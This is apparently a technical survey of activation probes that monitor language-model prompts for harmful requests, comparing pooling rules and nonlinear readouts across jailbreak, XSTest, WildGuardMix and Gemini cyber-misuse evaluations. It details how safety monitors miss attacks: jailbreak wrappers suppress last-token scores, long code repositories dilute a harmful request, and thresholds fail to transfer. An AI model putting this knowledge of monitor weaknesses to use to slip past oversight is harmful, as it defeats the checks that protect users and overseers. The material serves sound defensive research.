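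| Test prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in jailbreaks | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes caught at least 96% of direct requests from two other collections, so unfamiliar sources alone don't explain the misses. A lower threshold would catch more jailbreaks but raise even more false alarms.

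The training data may explain many of the false alarms. Han and colleagues had GPT-4 make harmless prompts from harmful ones by replacing the harmful words and keeping the sentence structure. For example, a request for household cleaners that could poison a neighbour's dog became a request for desserts to serve at a party. A readout can separate such pairs by detecting alarming words, the same shortcut that caused errors in the streaming probes. Han and colleagues' own probes flagged a question about killing a mosquito.

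### A wider probe

The SafeSwitch design is a small MLP with 64 hidden units and a ReLU, although Doda describes the readout as linear with a bottleneck. Han and colleagues compared several readouts on only the final prompt token of Llama-3.1-8B, so pooling could not affect the results. A linear readout reached an F1 score of 84.2, and six MLPs reached between 84.8 and 86.2. F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The nonlinearity therefore added at most two points, but the task was to predict harmful responses rather than recognise harmful requests.

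Doda increased the number of hidden units in steps from 64 to 1,024, which should improve detection if 64 were too few to represent the evidence in jailbreaks. Detection of jailbreaks rose from 72.2% to 78.0% for Llama, hardly changed for Mistral (86.9% to 87.6%) and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% for OLMo3. Mistral's rate was 91.9% at 512 units, so chance in training may matter about as much as the number of units.

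This makes a narrow hidden layer an unlikely cause, but the last token may still contain evidence of harm. The wider probes were trained on the same plain requests. If a jailbreak's last token signals harm along a direction that hardly varies among plain requests, extra width doesn't help a probe learn to use that direction. A probe trained on some jailbreaks might find it, but Doda did not train one.

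Doda's geometric measurements leave this possibility open. The probe's first layer reads a 64-dimensional space. At the last token, this space contains only 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared length of the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless training prompts, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% for the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts. A random direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations would have an expected share of 64/4,096, or 1.6%. The missed jailbreaks therefore differ from harmless prompts at the last token, but mostly in directions the probe does not read. That difference could reflect the wrapper instead of the harmful request inside it. Testing harmless requests in the same wrappers would help to distinguish these explanations, but the test sets include none.

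### Scores at earlier tokens

Doda then applied the same frozen probes to every token of the prompt. A token match located the original request in 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks.

| Model | Missed jailbreaks | Request located | Highest score within the request | Score at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 250 | 87 | 0.998 | 0.174 |
| Mistral-7B | 118 | 65 | 0.998 | 0.168 |
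| OLMo3-7B | 328 | 127 | 0.946 | 0.121 |

In every case where the harmful request was located in the prompt, the probe's score passed the threshold somewhere within the request but was below it at the final token. On samples of harmful requests without a jailbreak wrapper, the score at the final token averaged 0.89 or more. Doda concludes that the probe can detect the evidence earlier in the prompt but no longer at the final token, where it normally reads.

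With the threshold still at 0.5, max pooling flagged every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. For Llama, the highest token score in each XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as for the harmful requests within the jailbreaks that the final-token probe missed.

This also weakens the evidence from the token scores. If the probe scores 0.998 somewhere in a typical harmless prompt, a score of 0.998 within a harmful request does not show that it detected the harm. The comparison is not quite fair, because the maximum for XSTest covers the whole prompt and may come from a formatting token. Comparing only the users' text in both sets would be fairer.

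The readout was also trained only on final tokens, so it was never trained to give ordinary words low scores. Cunningham and colleagues' bioweapon probe, whose token scores were useful, was trained on averages over whole prompts. Doda's result therefore shows that a last-token readout cannot simply be reused with max pooling at the same threshold. A readout trained for max pooling, or a higher threshold, might do better.

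### A model of the whole sequence

Doda next built a detector that uses all the tokens in the user's message. It works in five steps:

1. Principal component analysis finds the 64 directions along which token activations vary most in a balanced set of harmful and harmless training prompts. Each activation becomes a list of 64 numbers, $z_t$.
2. Doda fits one hidden Markov model to the harmful prompts and another to the harmless ones. Each model assumes that every token comes from one of two unobserved states. A state has its own mean and variance for each of the 64 numbers, and fixed probabilities govern the switches between states from one token to the next.
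3. For a new prompt, each model computes how likely the whole sequence is, adding up all the possible paths through its states.
4. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, divided by the number of tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\big[\ln p_{\text{harmful}}(z_1,\dots,z_T) - \ln p_{\text{harmless}}(z_1,\dots,z_T)\big].$$

5. The detector flags the prompt if $S$ exceeds the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the training prompts. Doda did not use jailbreaks or XSTest to set it.

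For instance, a 50-token prompt with a log-likelihood of −4,000 under the harmful model and −4,100 under the harmless one has a score of +2.

| Model | Misses recovered | Jailbreaks flagged | XSTest prompts flagged | XSTest, final-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 236 of 250 | 98.1% | 9.5% | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 106 of 118 | 97.0% | 15.0% | 32.5% |
| OLMo3-7B | 310 of 328 | 97.0% | 6.0% | 36.0% |

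The detector caught more jailbreaks and raised fewer false alarms, so a change of threshold cannot explain the improvement. False-alarm rates of 6% to 15% would still be too high for a monitor that blocks requests automatically, although they were measured on XSTest, which is much harder than ordinary traffic.

The gain could come from pooling, nonlinearity or the order of the tokens, because all three changed at once. Suppose each hidden Markov model had only one state, with means $\mu^{+}_k$ and standard deviations $\sigma^{+}_k$ for harmful prompts and $\mu^{-}_k$ and $\sigma^{-}_k$ for harmless ones. The score would then be

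$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_k\left[\frac{(z_{t,k}-\mu^{-}_k)^2}{2(\sigma^{-}_k)^2} - \frac{(z_{t,k}-\mu^{+}_k)^2}{2(\sigma^{+}_k)^2} + \ln\frac{\sigma^{-}_k}{\sigma^{+}_k}\right],$$

which is a quadratic readout of each token with mean pooling. The second state and the switching probabilities make the order of the tokens matter too. Doda reports neither a one-state version nor a linear probe trained with mean pooling on the same tokens. Such a linear probe might have recovered many of the misses by itself.

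The detector may also be responding to the wrappers. Its score is an average, so harmless-looking tokens should dilute the signal from a harmful request. If a request takes up 20 of 200 tokens and the other 180 look harmless, the average favours the harmful model only if the request's tokens favour it more than nine times as strongly as the others favour the harmless one. A recovery rate of 90% or more suggests either that tokens after the request still carry its meaning or that the wrappers resemble harmful training prompts. In the second case, the detector would also flag harmless requests in jailbreak templates.

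Prompt length could also affect the scores. Within five of the six combinations of model and test set, longer prompts tended to score higher, with rank correlations between 0.25 and 0.48. Doda presents the detector as a diagnostic tool, not a finished monitor, and leaves tests on length-controlled jailbreaks to future work.

### Two harm directions 73 degrees apart

A readout trained on the last token may also measure something different from one trained on the whole prompt. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compares the two in four chat models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. One linear direction came from the last token's activation, and the other from the largest value of each activation coordinate across the prompt's content tokens (max pooling). Each fit used the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

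In the same layer of the same model, the two directions were 73 degrees apart on average (range 63 to 78). Unrelated directions in spaces this large are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so the two are related, but only weakly. The fitting methods also differed slightly, but that probably explains little of the angle, since the same two methods gave directions only 9 degrees apart when both used coordinate maxima.

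Both directions detected harm well, even when Llorente-Saguer swapped them:

| Direction fitted on | AUROC on last tokens | AUROC on coordinate maxima |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.991 | 0.940 |
| Coordinate maxima | 0.983 | 0.990 |

If harmless prompts cluster around (0, 0) and harmful ones around (2, 2), the horizontal and vertical directions each separate the two groups, even though they are 90 degrees apart. High accuracy therefore doesn't identify a single correct direction.

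Llorente-Saguer also removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted a new one. The AUROC fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8 on last tokens but changed by at most 0.02 on coordinate maxima. The last-token direction thus carries most of the linear evidence available at the last token, but almost none of the evidence that the coordinate-maxima method needs.

Calling either direction "the" harmfulness direction is therefore misleading, because each separates harmful from harmless prompts under one method of extracting activations. Llorente-Saguer says the measurements aren't enough to tell whether the two directions reflect separate features or the same feature seen in different ways. The extraction methods alone could create part of the angle between them. If harmful content lowers a coordinate at one token, the last token's activation may show the drop, but the maximum across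 tokens usually won't.

A last-token probe may respond partly to whether the model is about to refuse. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used the same method that produces the last-token direction to find a "refusal direction", whose removal stops a model from refusing. Removing that direction changed detection from coordinate maxima by no more than 0.003 AUROC. Jailbreaks are designed to prevent refusals, so they could lower a last-token probe's score even if the model still recognises the harm. Neither study tested this explanation on jailbreaks.

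For plain requests, a probe on the last token can work very well. On these four models, it gave a TPR of 0.908 at 1% FPR when the prompt included the chat template and 0.693 when it didn't. Coordinate maxima without the template gave 0.813. The template ends every prompt with the same markers, so the last token has a consistent role, much as it did in Cunningham and colleagues' suffix probe.

### Hallucinations in long answers

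Hallucination detection provides a check on another task, where the evidence is spread over much longer texts. Fujikawa and Sato treat each answer as a bag of tokens, as in multiple-instance learning. They tested detectors on LongFact++, a set of model answers with a median length of about 740 tokens. A language model with web search had checked the people, places and other entities in each answer, and they labelled an answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of those entities lacked support. For each of two Llama models, they trained on 1,000 answers and tested on 1,500.

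| Detector | What it reads | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | One position | 0.493 | 0.534 |
| LLMs Know | One position | 0.623 | 0.633 |
| SAPLMA | One position | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| HaMI | Mean of the top 10% of token scores | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| HaMI with semantic weighting | The same, after scaling activations by agreement among sampled answers | 0.711 | 0.663 |
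| MLP features, mean | All tokens | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| MLP features, largest value of each | All tokens | 0.783 | 0.739 |

All four detectors that combine positions beat all three that read only one position. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.59, so it doesn't explain the difference. The semantic entropy probe is a weak comparison because it learns to predict how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, not whether an answer is false. The best single-position detector, SAPLMA, is a small ReLU network in its original design, so a nonlinear readout alone is unlikely to explain the advantage.

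The benefit of pooling depended on answer length. On short answers from the 70B model, which averaged 25 to 35 tokens, the mean-pooled detector had a slightly lower average AUROC than SAPLMA (0.879 against 0.890). On the long answers, its AUROC was 0.10 higher than SAPLMA's.

HaMI, which uses only the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens, did worse than the mean of the MLP features on both models. Taking the largest value of each feature beat the mean on the 8B model but tied with it on the 70B model. Averaging may have an advantage here because the labels depend on the share of unsupported entities in the whole answer. In a long jailbreak, by contrast, a single short harmful request can determine the label.

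## Nonlinear classifiers tested with the pooling rule held fixed

Most of the experiments so far kept the readout linear and changed the pooling rule. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) instead varied the classifier. They averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens, then trained a linear classifier, an MLP and a polynomial on the same averages, so differences between the three can't come from the pooling rule.

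### From a linear probe to a polynomial

Let $z$ be the averaged activation, with $D$ coordinates $z_1, \dots, z_D$. A linear probe gives each coordinate a weight. A polynomial also gives a weight to every product of two coordinates, every product of three, and so on:

$$S = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, z_i z_j + \sum_{i,j,k} w_{ijk}\, z_i z_j z_k + \cdots$$

This form is far too large to use directly. Activations in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, have 5,376 coordinates, so the quadratic term would need about 29 million weights and the cubic term 155 billion. Oldfield and colleagues use a low-rank form instead. For the term of degree $k$, they project $z$ onto 64 learned directions $u_r$, raise each projection to the power $k$, and take a weighted sum:

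$$\sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_r\,(u_r \cdot z)^k .$$

Each degree has its own directions and weights, and every degree uses the same number of parameters, 344,128. Powers of sums still contain products of coordinates. For instance, $(z_1+z_2)^2 - (z_1-z_2)^2 = 4z_1z_2$, so two directions with opposite weights are enough to solve exclusive-or.

The full classifier goes up to degree five and has 1.38 million parameters for Gemma. The MLP has one ReLU layer, with the number of hidden units (257 for Gemma) chosen to match that parameter count almost exactly.

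### Stopping after any term

Oldfield and colleagues fit the linear probe first and freeze it, then train the quadratic term to correct the probe's errors, freeze that, and continue to degree five. The calculation can then stop after any term, and stopping after the first gives exactly the linear probe. If all the terms were trained together, only the full sum would be reliable.

A developer can choose one stopping point for all prompts or let the stopping point vary by prompt. If it varies, a sigmoid turns the running score into a probability after each term, and the calculation stops once that probability is far enough from 0.5. In the paper's illustration, "How do I make a bomb?" has a running score of −0.12 after the linear term, 0.62 after the quadratic term and 1.39 after the remaining terms, or probabilities of 0.47, 0.65 and 0.80. If the calculation continues only while the probability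 is between 0.4 and 0.6, it stops after the quadratic term and flags a prompt that the linear probe would have passed.

On Gemma, this cascade often did as well as the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. The cascade must therefore have stopped at the linear term for the great majority of prompts.

### What a nonlinear classifier can find in an average

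A classifier that receives only the average over tokens gives the same score to any two texts with the same average, even if their tokens differ. It therefore cannot select tokens, unlike an MLP that acts on each token before averaging.

A short passage still leaves a trace in the average, however, and a nonlinear classifier may make better use of it. Suppose one feature is active on tokens about poisons and another on tokens that ask for instructions, and only texts with both are harmful. Here are four invented texts:

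| Text | Average of poison feature | Average of instruction feature | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A history of poisons | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| A request for a cake recipe | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A long text with a short request for a poison | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.0036 |

No linear probe can rank the harmful text above the other three. The probe's two weights must add up to more than zero for the harmful text to outscore the small talk, but then either the history or the cake recipe scores higher still. The quadratic term ranks the harmful text first, but its advantage shrinks quickly as the text is diluted. If dilution makes the text ten times as long, each average falls to a tenth and their product to a hundredth.

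The product also doesn't show that the two features occurred together. Written out in terms of tokens, the square of a projection is

$$(u \cdot z)^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_s \sum_t (u \cdot x_s)(u \cdot x_t),$$

which combines every token with every other token. A text that mentions a poison on its first page and asks for a cake recipe on its last could get the same score as a request for a poison. Covariance pooling, by contrast, multiplies features within each token before averaging. Combining distant tokens can also be useful, for instance when a prompt sets up a harmful purpose early and makes its request much later. A separate MLP readout of each token, followed by a plain mean, has no direct way to do this, although the model's own attention may already have brought the information together.

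*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) replaced the linear classifier after mean pooling with an MLP in ResNet-18, a standard image network. Accuracy on whole images stayed about the same, but the results changed substantially when the same classifier was applied to single positions in the image. The paper suggests a similar explanation, that the MLP may rely on feature combinations that exist only after pooling.

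### Gains of about one point on harmful prompts

Oldfield and colleagues trained their classifiers on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to get past safeguards. It has about 86,800 training prompts and 1,725 test prompts. The researchers held out a random fifth of the training prompts for validation, which they used to tune each classifier and choose between two layers per model. The table gives test F1 in percent, averaged over five random seeds. The bilinear probe has a quadratic term but no linear one.

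| Classifier on the averaged activation | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| MLP | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial, degree five | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The MLP's gain over the linear probe averages 0.5 points and ranges from −0.05 to 1.16. The polynomial's gain averages 0.9 points and ranges from 0.04 to 1.35. The polynomial beats the MLP on all four models, by at most 0.71 points.

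The paper doesn't report how much these scores vary across seeds, and the choice of test prompts adds noise that retraining doesn't reduce. If about half the test prompts are harmful, one point of F1 corresponds to roughly 15 to 20 prompts. If two classifiers disagree on 60 prompts, the difference between their error counts has a standard error of about 8. A one-point gain is therefore only about twice its standard error, and most of the gains in the table are smaller than one point.

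Oldfield and colleagues compared the linear probe with the polynomial at six layers in each of three Llama models, which gives a better idea of how consistent the gain is. The table shows the polynomial's gain in F1.

| Model | Validation prompts: mean gain (range) | Test prompts: mean gain (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.3 (2.9 to 4.1) | 1.1 (0.5 to 1.8) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1 (1.7 to 2.4) | 0.6 (−0.05 to 1.3) |
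| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.9) | 0.4 (−0.07 to 0.8) |

The polynomial did better on the test prompts at 16 of the 18 layers, so the gain is probably real. But the gain was only about a third as large as on the validation prompts, which came from the same source as the training data. For Qwen3-30B, it fell from 1.85 points on validation prompts to 0.04 on test prompts. Much of the gain from the nonlinear terms therefore seems specific to the training collection. The random split may also have put similar prompts in both the training and validation sets, which would favour the more flexible classifier. The gain was smaller in the larger Llama models, perhaps because they represent harmfulness more linearly.

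The choice of layer can matter as much as the classifier. On Llama-3.2-3B, the polynomial gained 1.24 points in the main comparison, which considered only layers 16 and 20. When all six layers were considered, both classifiers had their best validation scores at layer 12, where the polynomial gained 0.16 points. On Gemma, the linear probe scored 1.17 points higher at layer 32 than at layer 40, which is more than the polynomial added at layer 32.

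At Gemma's layer 40, the polynomial's gain over the linear probe was concentrated in a few kinds of harm. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 79.0% on requests for private information about individuals, and from 67.1% to 76.3% on stereotypes and discrimination. It hardly changed on harmless prompts (93.4% to 93.5%), so the gain did not come from flagging more prompts overall. The percentages imply about 80 prompts in each of the two harm categories, so each gain amounts to seven or eight prompts. Both kinds of harm may depend on combinations, such as a named person and a request for an address. The gain seems to need several directions per term, because a polynomial with one direction per term did not reliably beat the linear probe.

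The larger gains came on a different dataset. The researchers took the Gemma classifiers trained on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 prompts of which about 7% are toxic:

| Classifier | Toxic prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 78.7% | 12.5% |
| MLP with five layers | 82.8% | 10.1% |
| Polynomial, degree five | 82.2% | 8.0% |

The polynomial caught more toxic prompts than the linear probe and raised about 200 fewer false alarms, a difference too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. This is the paper's best evidence that a nonlinear classifier helps when the pooling rule stays the same, but it comes from one model at layer 40, where the linear probe was relatively weak. The two datasets also define harm differently. For example, the nonlinear classifiers flagged "Show me some bikini wallpapers", which is labelled harmless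 in ToxicChat. Part of the gain could therefore come from a closer match to ToxicChat's definition. On a third dataset, of texts labelled by OpenAI's moderation categories, the polynomial caught 90.0% of harmful texts and the linear probe 85.4%, with almost the same share of false alarms (32.0% and 32.6%).

All these results use a probability threshold of 0.5, at which even the linear probe flags 6.6% of WildGuardMix's harmless prompts. The results therefore do not show how much nonlinearity would help at a false-positive rate of 1%.

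### A task on which the linear probe did best

More flexible classifiers can also do worse. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) compares probes that detect whether an AI agent has encountered a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent reads. On held-out data, linear probes at four layers had AUROCs from 0.948 to 0.972, while MLPs ranged from 0.892 to 0.947. A residual MLP, which adds a layer's input back to its output, averaged 0.897.

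All the probes in this comparison used the same learning rate, batch size and number of training passes. Those settings may have suited the linear probe better, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Oldfield and colleagues tuned their MLPs over 27 combinations of settings, and the tuned MLPs were never much worse than the linear probe.

### Sparse autoencoders and the largest value of each feature

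Another way to make a probe nonlinear is to transform the activations with a network trained beforehand without harm labels. A sparse autoencoder turns each activation $x$ into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct $x$. For feature $j$, it computes a weighted sum $p_j(x) = e_j \cdot x + b_j$, then applies a function $h$ that keeps the result if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero.

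Tillman and Mossing trained an autoencoder with about 512,000 features, of which about 64 are active on an average token. They took the largest value of each feature across the text and kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples. They then fitted a linear classifier:

$$S = b + \sum_j w_j \max_t h\big(p_j(x_t)\big).$$

Given enough training data, a classifier on autoencoder features, max-pooled across tokens, beat a linear probe on the last token's raw activation at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers. That comparison changes both the features and the pooling rule, so the researchers also tested the other combinations. Taking the maximum worked much better than reading the last token for autoencoder features, but taking the maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations made the probe worse.

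The autoencoder's nonlinear step was not the reason. Tillman and Mossing repeated the test with the largest value of $p_j$, before the function $h$, and the probe performed about equally well. This makes mathematical sense. Because $h$ never reverses the order of two values,

$$\max_t h\big(p_j(x_t)\big) = h\Big(\max_t p_j(x_t)\Big),$$

so its only effect is to set small maxima to zero after pooling. The benefit must come from the directions $e_j$ along which the probe takes its maxima.

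Changing the directions can give a linear classifier new information under max pooling, but not under mean pooling. The two texts that illustrated covariance pooling show why. One has tokens (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the other has tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1). The largest value of each coordinate is 1 in both texts, but the largest value along the direction that adds the two coordinates is 2 in the first text and 1 in the second. Tillman and Mossing argue that maxima make sense only when the directions are meaningful, which is more likely for an autoencoder's directions than for a model's raw coordinates. The autoencoder did need its nonlinearity and 136 billion tokens of initial training text to learn those directions.

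When training examples were scarce, classifying the sentiment of film reviews worked better with autoencoder features read at the last token than with their maxima. Using $p_j$ at the last token did about as well as using the raw activation, as expected, because a linear classifier on weighted sums of an activation is still a linear classifier on the activation.

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues tried both pooling rules on raw activations and on autoencoder features in their bioweapon classifiers. Maxima worked better for both kinds of input on synthetic prompts. When both used maxima, the features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better, so most of the gain came from pooling. It is unclear why maxima helped raw activations in this study but hurt them in Tillman and Mossing's, which used a different model and different tasks.

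Bricken and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with decision trees, which can require several features to be present at once. The trees did worse with both raw activations and features, so this is another case where a nonlinear classifier did not help, although a small tree also uses far fewer features than a linear classifier can.

The two studies had different results on whether autoencoder features help a classifier transfer to other languages. Bricken and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.96 with features and 0.90 with raw activations on prompts translated into several languages or written in encodings such as base64. Tillman and Mossing found that feature maxima transferred worse from English to other languages than a raw last-token probe did. One possible reason is that Bricken and colleagues had trained their autoencoder on extra biology text, whereas Tillman and Mossing used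 no text chosen for their tasks.

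## Cyber-misuse detection in Gemini

With the pooling rule fixed, nonlinear classifiers usually gained a point of F1 or less on harmful prompts. Kramár and colleagues changed both the pooling rule and the readout and saw much larger effects, mainly because some of their test prompts were close to a million tokens long. They were building probes for Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini.

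### Short training texts and million-token tests

The probes use activations from the layer halfway through the model. The listed training data consist of 3,175 texts: 1,928 short requests for help with an attack, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that develop into an attack over several turns. None of these sets contains long prompts.

The test sets are deliberately different. The long harmless prompts combine ordinary coding requests with whole code repositories and average more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks place a harmful request before the code, after it or just before the last repository. In a 900,000-token prompt, a 100-token request contributes one nine-thousandth of a mean taken over all tokens.

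Two other harmless sets are difficult for a different reason. One contains short security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The other contains conversations about security that never become malicious. The remaining attacks include multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks, and requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as part of a story.

Some of these sets are small. The published percentages correspond to 231 long attacks and 61 harmless multi-turn conversations. The paper lists 1,718 long attacks in its dataset sizes, but the researchers report discarding most of the long attacks because they shared requests with the training data.

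### One threshold for texts of every length

The total error is a weighted average of the error rates on the test sets. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security texts 2. The researchers chose these weights because real attacks are rare.

They set each probe's threshold by minimising the same measure on validation data, which contained short attacks and short ordinary prompts but no long texts. They applied that threshold to every test set. A probe can therefore fail on long prompts either by ranking harmful prompts no higher than harmless ones, or by ranking them correctly while all its scores shift up or down as prompts get longer. AUROC measures only ranking, so it would miss the second failure.

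As prompts get longer, harmless tokens pull an attack's average score towards that of ordinary code, while stray high scores become more likely to raise the maximum. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, a max probe flags about 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000.

### MultiMax and windowed attention

All the attention-type probes in the study first pass each activation $x_t$ through an MLP with two layers of width 100, which produces a shorter vector $y_t$. The ordinary attention probe then computes its query scores and values from $y_t$. Kramár and colleagues show that the output of one attention head is a running average, which a monitor can update token by token:

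$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v \cdot y_t - A_{t-1}), \qquad \beta_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot y_t}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}.$$

An EMA has the same form, but its $\beta$ is fixed at 0.5. In attention, $\beta_t$ shrinks as the text gets longer. After 900,000 ordinary tokens with a query score of 0, a token with a query score of 4 moves the average only 0.006% of the way towards its own value.

Training can overcome this by widening the gap in query scores. To receive half the total weight, a harmful passage of 20 tokens needs query scores about 3.9 points above the rest in a text of 1,000 tokens, and about 10.7 points above in a text of 900,000 tokens. Training on short texts puts little pressure on a probe to learn the larger gap.

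MultiMax, one of the study's new designs, removes the denominator. It has $H$ heads, each with its own learned vector $v_h$, and adds up the highest value that each head finds:

$$S = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_t\,(v_h \cdot y_t).$$

Ordinary tokens can no longer dilute a harmful one, but a single stray token can set a head's result.

The other new design keeps attention but confines it to short windows. The paper calls it the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe. For windows of ten tokens, the output of one head is

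$$\max_t\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}.$$

The denominator now covers ten tokens however long the text is. The standard version has ten heads.

A window's protection against stray tokens depends on the query. Suppose one token in a window has a value of +6 and the other nine have −1. If all ten have equal query scores, the window's result is −0.3. If the stray token's query score is 4 points higher than the others, the result is 5.0, close to the maximum of 6. Windows also prevent a reassuring word from offsetting an alarming one more than ten tokens away. In McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe, "research" and "purposes" offset "jammer" in this way.

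### Changing the pooling rule with a linear readout

The table shows the results for four of the probes. The last two both include the MLP.

| Result | Linear, mean | Linear, maximum of an EMA | MLP, attention | MLP, windowed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.55% | 0.0% | 1.23% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 16.78% | 10.07% | 6.71% |
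| Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged | 8.20% | 75.41% | 3.28% | 11.48% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 11.37% | 9.98% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 1.73% | 87.88% | 3.03% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.32% | 5.41% | 35.91% | 26.25% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.95% | 2.40% | 2.41% |
| Disguised attacks missed | 47.56% | 14.15% | 43.39% | 42.46% |
| Total error | 6.18% | 8.63% | 3.53% | 2.64% |

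The researchers trained the two linear probes the same way and changed only how they scored texts with them. Replacing the mean with the peak of an EMA cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.13% to 1.73%, so the linear readout evidently gave high scores to tokens in almost all of them.

The EMA also helped on much shorter prompts. It missed 2.95% of the jailbreaks, compared with 70.48% for the mean, and both flagged about the same share of ordinary short prompts. Better pooling with a linear readout was enough to catch most of the jailbreaks that the mean missed. However, the test sets include no harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates, so some of the gain could come from recognising the template instead of the harmful request inside it, as with Doda's sequence detector.

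The EMA raised false alarms much more often on two sets. It flagged 46 of the 61 harmless multi-turn conversations (75.41%), up from 5 (8.20%). On ordinary long prompts, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.5% to 13.55%. Because false alarms on ordinary traffic have the largest weight, the total error rose from 6.18% to 8.63%, even though the EMA missed fewer attacks of every kind.

The same scoring rule had clearly improved detection of bioweapon prompts in an earlier study, but that study measured how well the probe ranked prompts and did not apply a threshold set on short texts to very long ones. It also capped each token score with a sigmoid, which Kramár and colleagues' formula does not include.

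The training settings that weakened the linear baseline on public datasets may also have weakened both linear probes. This would affect comparisons with the MLP probes more than the comparison between the mean and the EMA.

### Changing the pooling rule with the MLP kept

Replacing attention with windowed attention cut the share of long attacks missed from 87.88% (203 of 231) to 3.03% (7 of 231). Total error fell from 3.53% to 2.64%. Both probes apply the same kind of MLP to each token, so this gain comes from the pooling rule.

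The benefit came mostly from the long prompts. The two probes missed almost the same share of jailbreaks and disguised attacks. Windowed attention did better on multi-turn attacks but raised more false alarms on three of the four harmless sets. He and colleagues later found that it usually did worse than ordinary linear attention on exchanges of about 3,000 tokens, which also suggests that its advantage is specific to a large jump in length.

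The attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the long attacks, which contradicts the researchers' claim that it overtriggers on long texts. Its scores on long texts may have been too low for a threshold chosen on short ones. A lower threshold for long texts might have caught many of the attacks it missed, but it is unclear how many because the researchers report no AUROC for the long prompts.

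The size of the gain also depends heavily on the weights in the error measure. Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the chosen thresholds let too many attacks through. They also publish the results with the original weight:

| Probe | Total error, misses weighted 5 | Total error, misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 6.18% | 1.63% |
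| Linear, maximum of an EMA | 8.63% | 3.90% |
| MLP, attention | 3.53% | 0.94% |
| MLP, windowed attention | 2.64% | 0.88% |

With the original weight, windowed attention reduces the attention probe's total error by about 6%, compared with 25% in the main results. The EMA does worse than the mean with either weight.

Replacing the linear mean probe with the attention probe lowers the total error from 6.18% to 3.53%, but it changes both the readout and the pooling rule. The largest improvement is on jailbreaks, where misses fall from 70.48% to 2.40%. The linear EMA probe achieved nearly the same rate without an MLP, so the pooling rule could account for most of that improvement. The attention probe raised fewer false alarms than the EMA probe on all four harmless sets. This may be due to the MLP, the learned token weights, or the use of the same scoring rule in training and evaluation.

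### Training with one rule and scoring with another

The study includes some evidence on that last possibility. The researchers trained several MLP probes with one pooling rule and scored them with another, choosing a new threshold each time. All the probes in this table have ten heads.

| Rule in training | Rule in scoring | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged | Total error |
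|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.28% | 3.53% |
| Attention | MultiMax | 0.0% | 43.97% | 70.49% | 21.93% |
| MultiMax | MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 3.28% | 5.35% |
| Windowed attention | Windowed attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 2.64% |
| Windowed attention | MultiMax | 1.73% | 1.85% | 11.48% | 2.50% |

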